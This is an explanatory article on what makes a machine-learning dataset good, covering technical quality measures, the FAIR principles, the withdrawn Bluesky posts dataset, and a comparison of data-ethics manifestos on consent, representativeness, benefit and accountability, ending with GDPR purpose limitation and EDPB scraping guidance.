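# What makes a dataset good: consent, representativeness, community benefit and accountability in machine learning

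## Datasets, technical quality and data governance

A dataset is a collection of examples (texts, images, recordings, rows in a table), often with labels, used to train or test a machine-learning model. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. The examples therefore determine much of what the model can do and whom it works for. Engineers have long judged datasets by technical criteria, such as whether entries are correct or missing. Scholars, activists and lawmakers have added civic and ethical criteria: whether people agreed to be in the data, whether the data cover those the model will affect, who benefits from the data, and who is accountable for the result.

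### From a recording to a model

Suppose a city's help line recorded 10,000 hours of calls in one year. The city wants a speech recogniser, software that turns speech into text, and has money to transcribe 1,000 of those hours. The calls are in four languages, with 7,000 hours (70%) in A, 2,000 (20%) in B, 800 (8%) in C and 200 (2%) in D.

The city collected the recordings before anyone thought about a dataset, and they cover only people who knew about the help line, called it that year and stayed on the line. Someone then selects the 1,000 hours, and transcribers type out what they hear. Their text becomes the label, the answer that the model should learn to give. Engineers use one part of the labelled hours, the training set, to fit the model and another, the validation set, to compare versions of it. They hold back a third part, the test set, until the end so that the final score reflects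 speech that played no part in building the model. The city then uses the recogniser on new calls. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, distinguish the "development population" behind the data from the "use population" on which the finished system is used, and point out that the two are not guaranteed to be alike.

Their paper includes a story that shows why the source of a fault matters. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, so she collects more pictures of women and the detector improves. A colleague whose model rates job candidates sees women scoring badly and also collects more data, but his model doesn't improve. Her dataset had too few women, while his had a bad label. He had trained the model on human ratings of candidates as a stand-in for actual ability, and more ratings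 from the same raters brought more of the same prejudice. The invented city could make either mistake. It could transcribe too little of language D, or it could hire transcribers who half understand D, in which case extra hours would mostly add errors.

Even a perfectly proportional sample can serve a small group badly. Training usually pushes down the average error over all examples, and that average is a weighted sum:

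overall error = Σ (share of group *g*) × (error on group *g*)

If the city's recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in A, B and C and 50% wrong in D, the overall error rate is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 50 = 5.9%, which looks respectable. Cutting the error rate in D from 50% to 40% would improve the average by 0.2 percentage points, about the same as cutting the rate in A from 5% to 4.7%. Developers who are judged on the average therefore have little reason to work on D. A test set of 100 hours drawn in the same proportions would contain only two hours of D, possibly from a handful of callers. Suresh and Guttag make the general point that when a group forms 5% of the population, sampling exactly in proportion will probably still leave the model weaker for that group.

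ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures that researchers used for years to train and compare image classifiers. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it did worse on several categories, including "bridegroom", when the pictures came from Pakistan or India. The choice of where to gather pictures was made by 2009, long before anyone used those classifiers on wedding pictures from Pakistan.

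### Technical quality

Technical quality means accuracy, completeness, consistency and fitness for a stated use, regardless of how the data was obtained. Because quality depends partly on the use, the same recordings could be excellent for counting calls per hour and useless for training a recogniser. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) traces the idea of fitness for use to a 1996 study in which Wang and Strong asked people who used data, rather than database designers, what quality meant to them. Industry programmes use a shorter list of six measurable dimensions.

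| Dimension | Measure | A defect in the invented call dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of compared records that match a trusted reference | The transcript has "fifteen" where the caller said "fifty" |
| Completeness | Share of required fields with a value | A call has no language marked |
| Consistency | Share of compared records that agree across systems | The call log gives language C, the transcript file D |
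| Timeliness | Age since the last update, against a set limit | Callers ask about a benefit that no longer exists |
| Validity | Share of records that satisfy every format rule | A call bears the date 31 February |
| Uniqueness | One minus the share of duplicates | One call sits in both the training set and the test set |

Darapaneni and colleagues applied these measures to 303 heart-disease records from the Cleveland Clinic, each with fourteen fields. Six cells were empty, so completeness was 99.9%. Validity and uniqueness were both 100%. They could not score accuracy because they lacked the clinic's own records on the same patients, or consistency because they had no second file to compare. For timeliness, they reported that the data were 38 years old, which makes them unsuitable for treating patients but still usable for teaching.

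Filling six empty cells in the clinic's file with the most common value in each column raised completeness to 100%. It also added six values that the clinic never recorded. The change was openly documented, but it shows how a quality score can rise without anyone learning more about the patients.

Organisations often combine the separate scores into a weighted average, DQ = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is the score on a dimension and *wᵢ* is the weight someone gave it. The weights reflect judgements that the combined score conceals. A trading firm will give timeliness a heavy weight, while a hospital will give more weight to accuracy. If nobody can measure accuracy, the average has to exclude it and covers only the dimensions that were easy to measure.

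Most quality programmes cite three frameworks: the data managers' handbook DAMA-DMBOK and the standards ISO 8000 and ISO/IEC 25012. None of them deals with training data, and the handbook does not cover representativeness or label quality. Newer instruments fill part of the gap, including the EU's AI Act, which sets quality criteria for the data used to develop high-risk systems.

### The FAIR principles

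A file whose contents score well on quality may still be useless to everyone except its maker if nobody else can find it, open it or tell what the columns mean. Researchers, publishers and funders who met in Leiden in 2014 raised this complaint and drafted the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016) gave the first formal account of these principles, which are meant to help machines as much as people use data. A program that encounters an unfamiliar dataset should be able to work out what kind of object it is, whether it suits the task, whether the licence and consent terms allow its use, and what to do next.

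GO FAIR US's *FAIR Principles* describes how to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Publishers make data findable by giving them a globally unique and permanent identifier, describing them with rich metadata (data about the data, such as who collected them and when) and registering them in a searchable index. They make data accessible by letting anyone with the identifier request them through an open and free protocol, which may include a login, and by keeping the metadata available even after the data are gone. *Workflow for health-related and brain data lifecycle* explains that interoperable data use formats and vocabularies agreed on by a field, so that other people can combine them with their own data. Reusable data are described well enough for others to replicate them or combine them in new settings.

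Data can be "accessible" in the FAIR sense without being open, though newcomers often confuse the two. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of highly sensitive personal data. A publisher who describes such data richly and states clear rules for requesting access has gone a long way towards meeting the FAIR principles, even if the data themselves remain restricted. A hospital could therefore do well on the FAIR principles while letting almost nobody see its records.

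Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures*, object that the FAIR criteria leave out relationships, differences in power and the history of how people collected the data, an objection also made in data-ethics manifestos. The 2016 FAIR paper includes consent among the things a program should be able to check, but a publisher could meet that condition with a machine-readable record showing that nobody had consented.

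### A dataset that passed and came down within a day

On 26 November 2024 Daniel van Strien, a librarian at the model and dataset sharing platform Hugging Face, uploaded one million public posts from the social network Bluesky. The posts came from the "firehose", a live public feed of all activity on the network. *1 Million Bluesky Posts*, the dataset's page, described the source, the collection script, every field, the intended uses and the known limits, including that the mix of languages might be skewed because people in some time zones were asleep during collection.

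Nobody published a quality assessment of the Bluesky dataset, but it does well on most of the criteria above. The text was a direct copy of what people had written, so there was little reason to doubt its accuracy. Each post had its own identifier and a timestamp, and the data were recent. Anyone could find the dataset, download it in a common file format and read what it was for. An assessor might have quibbled with the licence line, which only pointed to Bluesky's terms of service. The dataset was fit for its stated use, as a sample for experiments with social media text.

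Hundreds of people replied in anger, and van Strien removed the data by the next day. According to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024), he wrote that his approach had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". Many critics wanted an opt-in rule, under which posts enter a dataset only if their author agrees. Others answered that the posts were public anyway. That is a fair point about reading individual posts, but a weaker defence of copying a million of them, with each person's handle, for a purpose the writers had not heard of. Although the dataset included these handles, its description asked users not to de-anonymise anyone.

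The anger had little to do with the dataset's size. 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* contrasts the case with an earlier research dataset of 235 million Bluesky posts, whose makers had anonymised it and told people how to have their posts excluded. It also reports that after the apology, other users uploaded larger datasets with the names still in, including one of 298 million posts, partly to taunt the people who had complained. Van Strien left the description page online so that the discussion could continue. FAIR also recommends keeping a dataset's description available when the data are gone.

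### Data governance and data management

Van Strien could make, publish and withdraw the dataset on his own authority. Data governance concerns who decides how data are collected, used, shared, corrected and deleted, and under what rules. In 2010, Khatri and Brown divided these decisions into five domains (principles, quality, metadata, access and lifecycle) and named who has the right to decide in each. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) opens its review of the field with their scheme.

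Data management means carrying out the decisions made in data governance. In the invented city, governance means deciding whether recordings of help-line calls may be used for anything beyond answering the call, how many transcription errors are tolerable in each language, who may listen to the audio, and when the city must destroy it. Management means converting the files, checking a sample of transcripts, setting the passwords and deleting the recordings on the appointed date. A city can manage its recordings very well without anyone having decided whether they should become training data. Darapaneni and colleagues warn about a related problem, in which organisations appoint data stewards (staff responsible for quality in one area) but give them no rules to enforce.

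Darapaneni and colleagues define governance broadly, to include quality, privacy, security, ethical use and legal compliance, in a whole society as well as in a firm. The United Nations also uses the term at the scale of a society. UNCTAD, its trade and development body, lists a meeting on 4–5 November 2026 of a working group on data governance with 27 state members and 27 others. Within an organisation, though, Darapaneni and colleagues name the board, the chief data officer or a data council as the accountable party. All of these belong to the organisation that holds the data, so the help line could properly assign every decision right without giving any to its callers.

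### Four civic standards

Four standards recur in proposals for judging datasets on non-technical grounds. Consent means that people gave permission freely, understood the use and can withdraw it. Representativeness means that the dataset reflects a specified population well, though writers use the word in several senses. Community benefit means that the people the data came from benefit through services, payment, skills or knowledge. Accountability means that a named party must explain its decisions about the data to others who can question them and impose consequences.

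Technical safeguards such as anonymisation can protect people without giving them a say in how their data are used. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that supports people in distress by text message, shared conversations with Loris.ai, which used them to build software for customer-service agents. This use had nothing to do with why people had texted. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, the charity said that the data were secure, anonymised and free of identifying details, but that it was ending the arrangement because its community did not want it. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that one board member said they had been "wrong" to agree to it.

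The standards can also conflict, because consent protects individuals while representativeness concerns a population. If the invented city asks every caller for permission and half of the D speakers refuse, perhaps for good reasons, its 200 hours of D shrink to about 100, and the recogniser will probably work worse for the D speakers who agreed. Carroll and colleagues consider the exclusion of Indigenous peoples' data as regrettable as its misuse, because exclusion leaves those peoples out of whatever others build.

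Community benefit can conflict with proportional representation. A proportional sample would give language D 20 of the 1,000 transcribed hours, and the city may have to take hours from language A, whose speakers make most of the calls, to build a recogniser that works for D's speakers. Protecting privacy can also conflict with accountability and consent. The city must know which recording belongs to whom to let a caller withdraw or an outside auditor trace a complaint. If it destroys that link to protect callers, they can no longer withdraw their recordings.

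## What data-ethics manifestos ask for

Much of the wording of the four civic standards comes from manifestos, which are nonbinding public statements of principles by practitioners, scholars and activists. Some are advice from data managers to their colleagues, others are political demands, and one grew out of an industry summit. Their similar vocabulary makes them seem to agree more than they do.

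### The Good Data Manifesto

Claire Trenham and Adam Steer are Australian data practitioners who have managed collections measured in petabytes (millions of gigabytes). Much of their work concerns geospatial data (data tied to places on the Earth). Their manifesto appeared in *Good Data* (Daly, Devitt and Mann, 2019), a collection of essays that also includes work by lawyers, activists and social scientists. The three editors had spent years criticising bad data practices and wanted to describe good ones.

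Trenham and Steer say they are neither ethicists nor privacy experts. They complain that standards bodies concentrate on formats and metadata, while few people ask whether to collect data at all, or how long it should last, until something goes wrong. They cite the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018, in which a third party exploited the data of a social media company's users.

Trenham and Steer say good data are usable, collected with respect for human rights and the natural world, published, revisable, and a form of useful social capital, meaning shared resources and understandings that help people trust one another. They give by far the most space to usability, where they want stated uncertainties, formats that software will still read in ten years, prompt release and a clear licence. (In Australia, data without a licence count as "all rights reserved", even if the publisher meant to share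 them.) They also discuss representativeness under usability, though not by that name. They warn that social media users are not a random sample of a population, and ask whether a survey reached people in their native language.

Respect for the natural world covers the energy used to store data that nobody needs and the danger of publishing the locations of endangered species. Trenham and Steer want data to be "as open as possible", with exceptions for privacy. They cite the fitness app Strava, whose published heatmap of users' activity could reveal military sites. Revisable data can be corrected, with old versions kept, and are eventually retired. Services should keep personal data only as long as the immediate use requires, unless the person chooses otherwise.

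Trenham and Steer turn the five headings into a table of twelve questions. They say the National Public Toilet Map, an Australian government dataset, meets all the relevant criteria. The right-hand column below shows how each heading applies to it.

| Good data are | Questions to ask | The National Public Toilet Map |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | Is the purpose clear? Are these the best data for the task? Do the makers describe limits and uncertainties? Can people find, open and read the data? Could someone reproduce them? If the data are open, is the method open too? | People need to find a toilet that suits them. Both people and computers can read the files, and anyone can check an entry by going there. Trenham and Steer do not discuss its errors or its method. |
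| Collected with respect for rights and nature | Did someone collect the data for this purpose, and not incidentally? | Probably yes. The entries describe buildings, so hardly anyone's privacy is at stake. |
| Published | Do the data have a permanent identifier and a version? Do they carry a suitable licence? | The government's open data portal offers the map with a licence and past versions. |
| Revisable | Could participants realistically opt out? Do the data depend on time? | There are no participants. Toilets open and close, and the past versions let users follow the changes. |
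| A source of useful social capital | Have we considered the ethics of the data? | Developers build apps on the map, which help parents of infants, people with continence problems and people with reduced mobility. |

The map is a good dataset, but an easy case, because it contains no data about people. The invented city's help-line recordings would do much worse. They fail the only question under rights, because the city did not record the calls to train a speech recogniser. They also fail the question about opting out, because callers who have never heard of the project can't realistically do so. Most datasets that developers scrape from the web would fail the same two questions.

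Trenham and Steer do accept some reuse, calling a second use "defensible" if someone can demonstrate that the data are valid for it. That is a technical test, and the city might pass it without asking any callers.

The manifesto is also inconsistent about consent. Its table includes a question about whether people could opt out, but a heading in the accompanying text states that personal data should be opt-in. The two rules give opposite results for people who don't reply. If the invented city wrote to 5,000 callers and 4,000 never replied, an opt-out rule would keep those 4,000 people's recordings and an opt-in rule would exclude them.

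The manifesto's other three examples are less tidy than the toilet map. Cochrane reviews pool comparable medical studies, which reduces uncertainty (pooling four independent, equally precise studies halves the standard error) and dilutes the influence of any one company. OpenStreetMap is a world map that anyone can edit and that volunteers and professionals maintain under a code of conduct. Australia's electoral commissions publish results for each polling place, which lets citizens check an election. Trenham and Steer add a caveat about privacy. In some Australian elections voters may rank individual candidates, and 20 candidates allow about 2.4 quintillion complete orderings, so an unusual ballot at a small polling place may be traceable to a single voter.

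### Why FAIR data may not be good

Trenham and Steer accept the FAIR principles and include them under usability. They would extend them to "FAIRER" by requiring that data also be ethical, meaning that no entity is harmed by their collection or use, and revisable. Data Smart Schools' *'Good Data'* (2019), an early commentary from outside their field, singled out these two additions. Trenham and Steer doubt that the longer acronym is enough, because data could meet the FAIRER criteria and still lack a proper licence or an account of their uncertainties, and a publisher's definition of "ethical" may differ from everyone else's.

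Trenham and Steer's example of data that are FAIR but not good is the results of wartime experiments on human beings. Researchers could publish such data openly and learn physiology from them. Trenham and Steer object that nobody may ever repeat the experiments, so the data can't be reproduced. This seems a strange objection to choose, since the victims never consented, and that objection falls under the manifesto's own heading on human rights.

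### The editors' fifteen principles

The book's editors, Devitt, Mann and Daly, then drew on many of its chapters, including Trenham and Steer's, to compile a longer list in *Principles of ‘Good Data’*. They call the list preliminary and sort it into four groups.

| Group | Principle | Subject of the chapter behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging colonial and neoliberal practices | 1. Data subjects direct collection, analysis and use, in place of those in power | Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about them |
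| | 2. Communal data sharing can help communities take part in decisions | Data cooperatives |
| | 3. People and groups should have access to their own data, for sustainable communal living | Household solar energy |
| Empowering citizens | 4. Good data reveal and challenge the political and economic order | Critical digital studies |
| | 5. Citizen-led data initiatives empower citizens | Smart cities |
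| | 6. Security, anonymity and encryption are integral to good democracy | Persecution of dissidents in Turkey |
| | 7. Open data enable activism | An index of government openness |
| | 8. Activists must go ahead with "good enough" data | Evidence of war crimes in Syria |
| Justice | 9. Users must be able to understand and control their personal data | Connected devices |
| | 10. Technology must respect personal relationships | Smart homes |
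| | 11. Collection and use must be consensual, fair and transparent | Genomic data |
| | 12. Measures of fairness and other values should be explicit | Predicting reoffending |
| Good practice | 13. Data should be usable and fit for purpose | The Good Data Manifesto |
| | 14. Data should respect human rights and the natural world | The Good Data Manifesto |
| | 15. Data should be published, revisable and useful as social capital, where appropriate | The Good Data Manifesto |

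The eighth principle departs furthest from ordinary ideas of data quality. In March 2017 two attacks hit the Syrian town of al-Lataminah. Students at a human rights laboratory in Berkeley analyzed nine videos that journalists and citizens had posted online. Their work suggested that the attackers had used chemical weapons and that at least one strike had targeted a medical facility. The nine videos are a poor dataset by the measures of completeness or representativeness, but investigators may never get anything better. Principle 11 seems to require consent from everyone who appears in them, and some of those people may be dead or impossible to find.

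Devitt and her co-authors answer such problems by saying that the principles depend on context and that the distinctions "should be fairly obvious", but they are less obvious than that. *Principles of Good Data* (Devitt, Mann and Daly, 2019), presented at a conference that October, regrouped the list under Community, Rights, Usability and Politics. It put consent under Usability and left only one principle, on respect for people and nature, under Rights. But a recording can be usable without anyone's consent, which is the difficulty in the invented city.

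The conference paper gives a fuller answer to what "good" means. It assumes a hybrid moral theory, in which some moral facts, perhaps including the value of tolerance, hold everywhere and others vary between cultures. Disagreement is therefore to be expected, and the paper recommends deciding case by case after consulting people who are usually ignored. It also describes its aim as "supererogatory", meaning beyond what duty requires. This is an unusual description of a list that includes consent, since most people would count asking permission as a duty.

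### Refusals and commitments

Ten feminist scholars took a much harder line on consent in *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (Cifor, Garcia and colleagues, 2019), which they drafted after a workshop at the University of Michigan in August 2019. It has 32 pairs of sentences, each beginning with "We refuse" and continuing with "We commit". They explain that feminists disagree about many positive goals but can still join in refusing what they have inherited.

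In their fifteenth refusal, Cifor and colleagues reject consent that is given with one click on the terms of service and lasts forever. They commit instead to a model from Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organisation, under which consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Elsewhere they point out that not everyone can safely opt out, and ask for "no" to be a real option in every online interaction. They also refuse the use of data about people in perpetuity. They want collections "laid to rest" when they stop serving the people they describe, whereas Trenham and Steer would keep old versions for future research.

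Cifor and colleagues also change what representation means. They refuse research *about* minoritised people and commit to research with them and for them, so including more of a group's data is not a gain if outsiders keep control. They explicitly refuse always-on facial recognition and predictive policing. They also refuse "phony" codes of ethics that let the makers of a system escape responsibility, and some readers would make the same charge against other manifestos.

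### A manifesto for data teams

The Manifesto for Data Practices grew out of a 2017 summit in San Francisco, where leaders in data science decided that their field had problems like those the Agile movement had addressed in software development. Agile began with a short manifesto in favour of quick, flexible teamwork, and the group wanted an "Agile for Data", as Patrick McGarry of the software company data.world told the Linux Foundation (2019). The company launched the data manifesto in March 2018 with dozens of authors and more than 1,000 signatories, and promised organisations a way to maximise their data's "internal value and societal impact" (data.world, 2018).

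A year later it had 35 authors and 1,728 signatories, according to ADTmag's *Open Source Project Fosters Data Teamwork Best Practices* (2019), which prints its four values (inclusion, experimentation, accountability and impact) and twelve principles in full. Signatories undertake to recognise bias in themselves and their data, protect the privacy and security of people in the data, consider the ethical implications of their choices and discuss errors openly. None of the principles mentions consent, and inclusion refers mainly to diverse teams and accessible projects. Data should improve the lives of customers and organisations as well as users and communities.

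### African feminist and AI principles

In July 2023, Pollicy, a Ugandan collective of feminist technologists and data scientists, brought together 25 activists, lawyers, academics and human rights defenders from across Africa. Pollicy's *Afro-Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023) contains the ten declarations that followed. They include full control over personal data, data collection tools that researchers create together with women, and an end to policies that treat women as one uniform group. The manifesto also rejects using data for profit and to manipulate behaviour. Some declarations go well beyond datasets and call for the punishment of online abusers, flexible funding of feminist work and joy as a form of resistance.

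One declaration opens by demanding that "Data Sovereignty should be eliminated!" but does not define the term. In the same paragraph, the drafters object that communities supply the data and suffer the harm, and promise to press governments to build data centres on the continent, which many people would call a demand for data sovereignty. Cifor and colleagues commit themselves to data sovereignty for Indigenous peoples. The two groups may want similar things, but the slogan obscures this.

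The most widely used feminist principles come from *Data Feminism* (D'Ignazio and Klein, 2020). Its seven principles for people who work with data are to examine power, challenge it, question binaries and hierarchies, value emotion and bodily experience, consider context, draw on many perspectives, and credit the labour behind the data. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) returns to these principles and suggests two more, on environmental impact and consent. Klein and D'Ignazio argue that the benefits of AI go mostly to the rich while poorer countries bear much of the environmental harm, and they report that Google used 5.6 billion gallons of water in one year, 20% more than the year before.

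Klein and D'Ignazio propose the consent principle with some hesitation. They note feminist objections that the Planned Parenthood model of consent focuses too much on individuals, is too simple and treats every case as a yes or a no. They think a principle may still be useful if it covers collective or interdependent consent. Individual consent falls short for a family photograph, for example, because the person who uploads it can agree only for themselves. Klein and D'Ignazio argue that such photographs, social media posts and artworks should not enter training data without their makers' knowledge.

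### Declarations of 2025 and 2026

Recent declarations deal more directly with training data, and their largest disagreement is over the web. Organisations that build AI in Europe agreed the declaration Web Data for European Public AI in Berlin on 6 October 2026. Masanès (2026), in *Europe’s AI runs on web data it does not control*, reports that it had 24 signatories by 8 December. The signatories want governments to treat the crawling, storing and indexing of the public web as public infrastructure, like satellite navigation, and to keep it open to everyone who builds on it. Masanès's announcement discusses who should fund and govern the web data but doesn't mention the consent of the people who wrote the pages.

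The Manifesto on AI from European Visual Artists is signed by organisations that manage artists' rights across Europe. HumanXAI's *The Artifact Remembers* (2026) describes it as treating copyright as a fundamental human right. On that view, a picture on a public page still belongs to somebody, even if the crawler that collects it is publicly funded.

AI Commons, a coalition with more than 45 partners, tries to take both sides in its March 2026 manifesto. The manifesto argues that AI was made from everybody's knowledge, so "we are not outsiders asking for access", and that every person has a right to benefit. It tells developers to publish where their training data came from and to respect permissions. It also says creators should be able to find out how their work is used and to challenge systems that affect their lives. The companion *Global Data Pledge*, launched in July 2026, invites governments,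 publishers and archives to make data available in return for a commitment to reciprocity.

Other recent texts are more general. Global Data Innovation's *Digital Trust Manifesto* (2026), launched in Brussels, calls for consent that is meaningful, informed and built into the technology. *The Data Values Manifesto*, from Data4SDGs, a partnership on data for the UN's development goals, makes five demands, on representation, public participation, skills, transparency and funding. The partnership was still collecting examples of the manifesto's use in 2025. The longer text, *The #DataValues Manifesto*, calls for people to have their needs captured in data "as they define them".

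### The manifestos compared

| Text | Who speaks, and for whom | Consent | Representation | Benefit | Accountability | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Data Manifesto, Trenham and Steer | Two data managers, for people who make or use data | Opt-in in the text, opt-out in the table | Sound sampling, surveys in people's own language | Trust and usefulness across society | State who funded and collected the data, and why | Keeping personal data by default |
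| Fifteen principles, Devitt and colleagues | Three academics, for data subjects and citizens | Consensual use, control by users | Communities direct the data about them | Self-government and activism | Explicit measures of fairness | Collection that only the powerful control |
| Manifest-No, Cifor and colleagues | Ten feminist scholars, for minoritised people | Freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic, specific | Self-representation | Communities' own thriving and joy | No ethics codes that serve as cover | Perpetual use, coerced permission, predictive policing |
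| Manifesto for Data Practices, data.world | Data professionals, for data teams | Absent; privacy instead | Diverse teams, awareness of bias | Users, customers, organisations, communities | Fix mistakes, invite criticism | Nothing outright |
| Afro-Feminist manifesto, Pollicy | African feminists, for women, girls and gender-nonconforming people | Full control of personal data | Research created together with women | Infrastructure and funding in Africa | Transparency in internet governance | Data use for profit and manipulation |
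| Data Feminism for AI, Klein and D’Ignazio | Two American academics, for AI researchers | Proposed, in collective forms | Many perspectives, attention to missing data | Systems that build excluded people's power | Evaluation before release | Taking online work without its makers' knowledge |
| Data Values Manifesto, Data4SDGs | A development partnership, for the public | A say in design and collection | People shape how data represent them | Everyone shares in it | Public participation | Nothing outright |
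| AI Commons manifesto, AI Commons | A coalition, for everyone whose knowledge went into AI | Respect for permissions | Everyone counts as a source | A right for every person | A right to know and to challenge | Training that ignores permissions |
| Digital Trust Manifesto, Global Data Innovation | Companies, civic groups and officials, for people AI will affect | Meaningful, informed, built in | Every voice AI will touch | Human creativity alongside AI | Named as a value | Nothing outright |
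| Web Data for European Public AI, Masanès | 24 organisations, for those who build AI in Europe | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Open to all who build on the data | Government in the public interest | Nothing outright |

Texts in which companies play a large part tend to contain no prohibitions. Those by scholars and activists contain many, but scholars and activists control few large datasets. Almost every text discusses accountability, though usually without specifying who must answer, to whom, or what happens if they refuse.

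### Vague, unenforced and contradictory

Signing a manifesto commits the signatory to very little. Masanès states that signing the Berlin declaration creates no financial or legal obligation, and nobody checks what the 1,728 supporters of the Manifesto for Data Practices did afterwards. Trenham and Steer hoped for more, suggesting that the many such documents then appearing might soon become formal guidelines, as happened in medical ethics in the twentieth century. Seven years later, the UN working group on data governance is still at an early stage. Its secretariat has produced a third version of a background note, UN CSTD's *Overview of data principles* (2025), to guide members through the principles.

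*From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026), on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how large-scale scraping, often without explicit consent or payment, fed widely used datasets such as Common Crawl and LAION-5B. LAION has signed the Berlin declaration, and the Common Crawl Foundation supports it as an observer. Their support doesn't conflict with scraping, because the declaration is about public infrastructure, but it shows how easily an organisation can pick the manifesto that suits what it already does.

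Vague wording makes it easier for teams to pick what suits them. Almost any team can answer yes to "Have we considered ethics around the data?" "Consent" is also vague, though less so, because it means different things for different data. *Rethinking AI data* compares a set of hospital X-rays, for which European law requires confidentiality and consent, with an archive of news articles, whose owners can opt out of AI training under EU copyright rules. If a manifesto simply asks for consent, the reader has to guess which of these it means.

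*TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for comparing dataset documentation, is more exact. It breaks consent into nine questions, including whether consent was voluntary and informed, whether people can revoke it after collection has ended, and whether there is a deadline for handling their requests. For benefit, the test is whether the documentation names and justifies a specific benefit to data subjects. An assessor can answer these questions, but they cover only what the documentation mentions, so a careless publisher could satisfy them by writing the right things.

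The sharpest contradiction concerns openness. Devitt and colleagues want data to be open so that citizens can organise, but they also want data subjects to control data about themselves. They acknowledge the tension and allow data to be withheld for ethical reasons. Some Manifest-No contributors doubt that openness should be the default. In *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO* (Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues, 2023), Jas Rault writes that following a community's own rules often conflicts with open-data principles. Rault's examples include Mukurtu, a system for managing collections that gives people different levels of access according to an Indigenous community's priorities, and Pollution Reporter, an app that helps people near Ontario's refineries link pollution to health harms without collecting any data about them.

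The manifestos also lead to different judgments of the million Bluesky posts that van Strien published in 2024. He documented and published them well, as Trenham and Steer ask, but Cifor and colleagues would have objected before he collected any.

Trenham and Steer reply most directly to such criticism. They don't expect any good dataset to "tick every box", and suspect that for some data this is logically impossible. They wanted people to think about quality in a way that scores for FAIR data don't encourage. This is a reasonable defence of a list of questions, but Trenham and Steer never say which questions matter most, so a dataset could satisfy ten of the twelve, fail the two on purpose and opting out, and still be considered good.

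Some manifestos aim only to persuade. *Not Just Another Manifesto* (2026), a feminist text on citizen science, describes itself as an invitation and "not a prescriptive call". By contrast, the Berlin signatories ranked their four principles, so that the earlier one takes precedence when two conflict. Few of the other texts offer such a rule, though readers who have to make decisions need one.

### Whether principles change practice

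There is little evidence that these texts change how people make datasets, and most of it is about who has used their principles. Klein and D'Ignazio list academics and public bodies that have used theirs. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of partnerships between AI developers and community organisations, adds fields ranging from disaster relief and COVID-19 data to textile design. In *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), researchers used three of the principles to design workshops for people who label data, and aimed to acknowledge the intellectual and emotional work involved. The principles did affect these researchers' practice, but the researchers had chosen them because they already agreed with them.

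The case studies in Data4SDGs (2025) have a similar limit. The partnership behind the Data Values Manifesto gathered them to inspire other organisations, so it had no reason to look for places where the manifesto made no difference. The best-documented result of the Manifesto for Data Practices is training. Its backers turned it into free courses, and LF AI & Data (2020), a foundation for open-source projects, took it on as an incubation project. A better test of a manifesto's effect would compare the datasets that signatories made before and after signing with those of similar people who never signed.

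Klein and D'Ignazio cite a 2022 paper which found that studies of fairness in AI had only weakly applied intersectionality, the idea that forms of disadvantage such as race and gender combine. They also cite a review of research at a leading conference on fairness and accountability, which called for more work on concrete uses and on people's experiences. If specialists apply these principles so weakly, engineers who sign a manifesto and work to deadlines will probably do no better.

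## Deciding whether to make the dataset

Machine-learning researchers are as open as data managers to Trenham and Steer's complaint that few people ask whether to collect data at all. According to the textbook *Fairness and machine learning* (2021), their data collection has followed no established theoretical framework. Four questions would give the decision some order, and an unsatisfactory answer to one can end the project before anyone spends time on the next:

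1. What is the dataset for?
2. Would a smaller dataset, or one that already exists, do the job?
3. Who could it harm, including people who are not in it?
4. Who can stop the project, and until when?

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

Two principles in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, bear on the first two questions. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose, and not to use them later in a way incompatible with that purpose. Data minimisation limits the organisation to the data necessary for the purpose, so its effect depends on how narrowly the organisation states that purpose. Almost any amount of data can look necessary for "improving our services", but "turning calls into text so that staff can search them" gives no reason to keep callers' home addresses.

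Purpose limitation allows an organisation to reuse data for some new purposes. The organisation has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect those people, and what safeguards exist. A shop is unlikely to break the rule by using delivery addresses to trace late parcels, but it probably would by selling them to a credit-scoring firm. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, presumes that reuse for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose. It lists six factors that make something research, including independence, verifiability and a possible contribution to knowledge. An organisation whose project lacks them has to justify calling it research.

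Developers of general-purpose models have trouble with both purpose limitation and data minimisation, because they often can't say what the model will be used for. The board published draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI in July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. The draft tells developers to comply with purpose limitation and to take measures so that they process only necessary information (EDPB, 2026). It also applies to companies that acquire a dataset someone else scraped (Sidley, 2026). But according to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the board also gives guidance on how developers can describe their interest in a general-purpose model before they have decided on its end use. This is a large concession, because it is hard to see what text would be unnecessary if the purpose is "a model that can do many things".

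The draft also contains a good reason to settle these questions early. As Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) points out, the board concedes that collectors may not always know what they have collected, and that a model can't easily unlearn what it has learned. A developer who waits until after training to decide has few options left.

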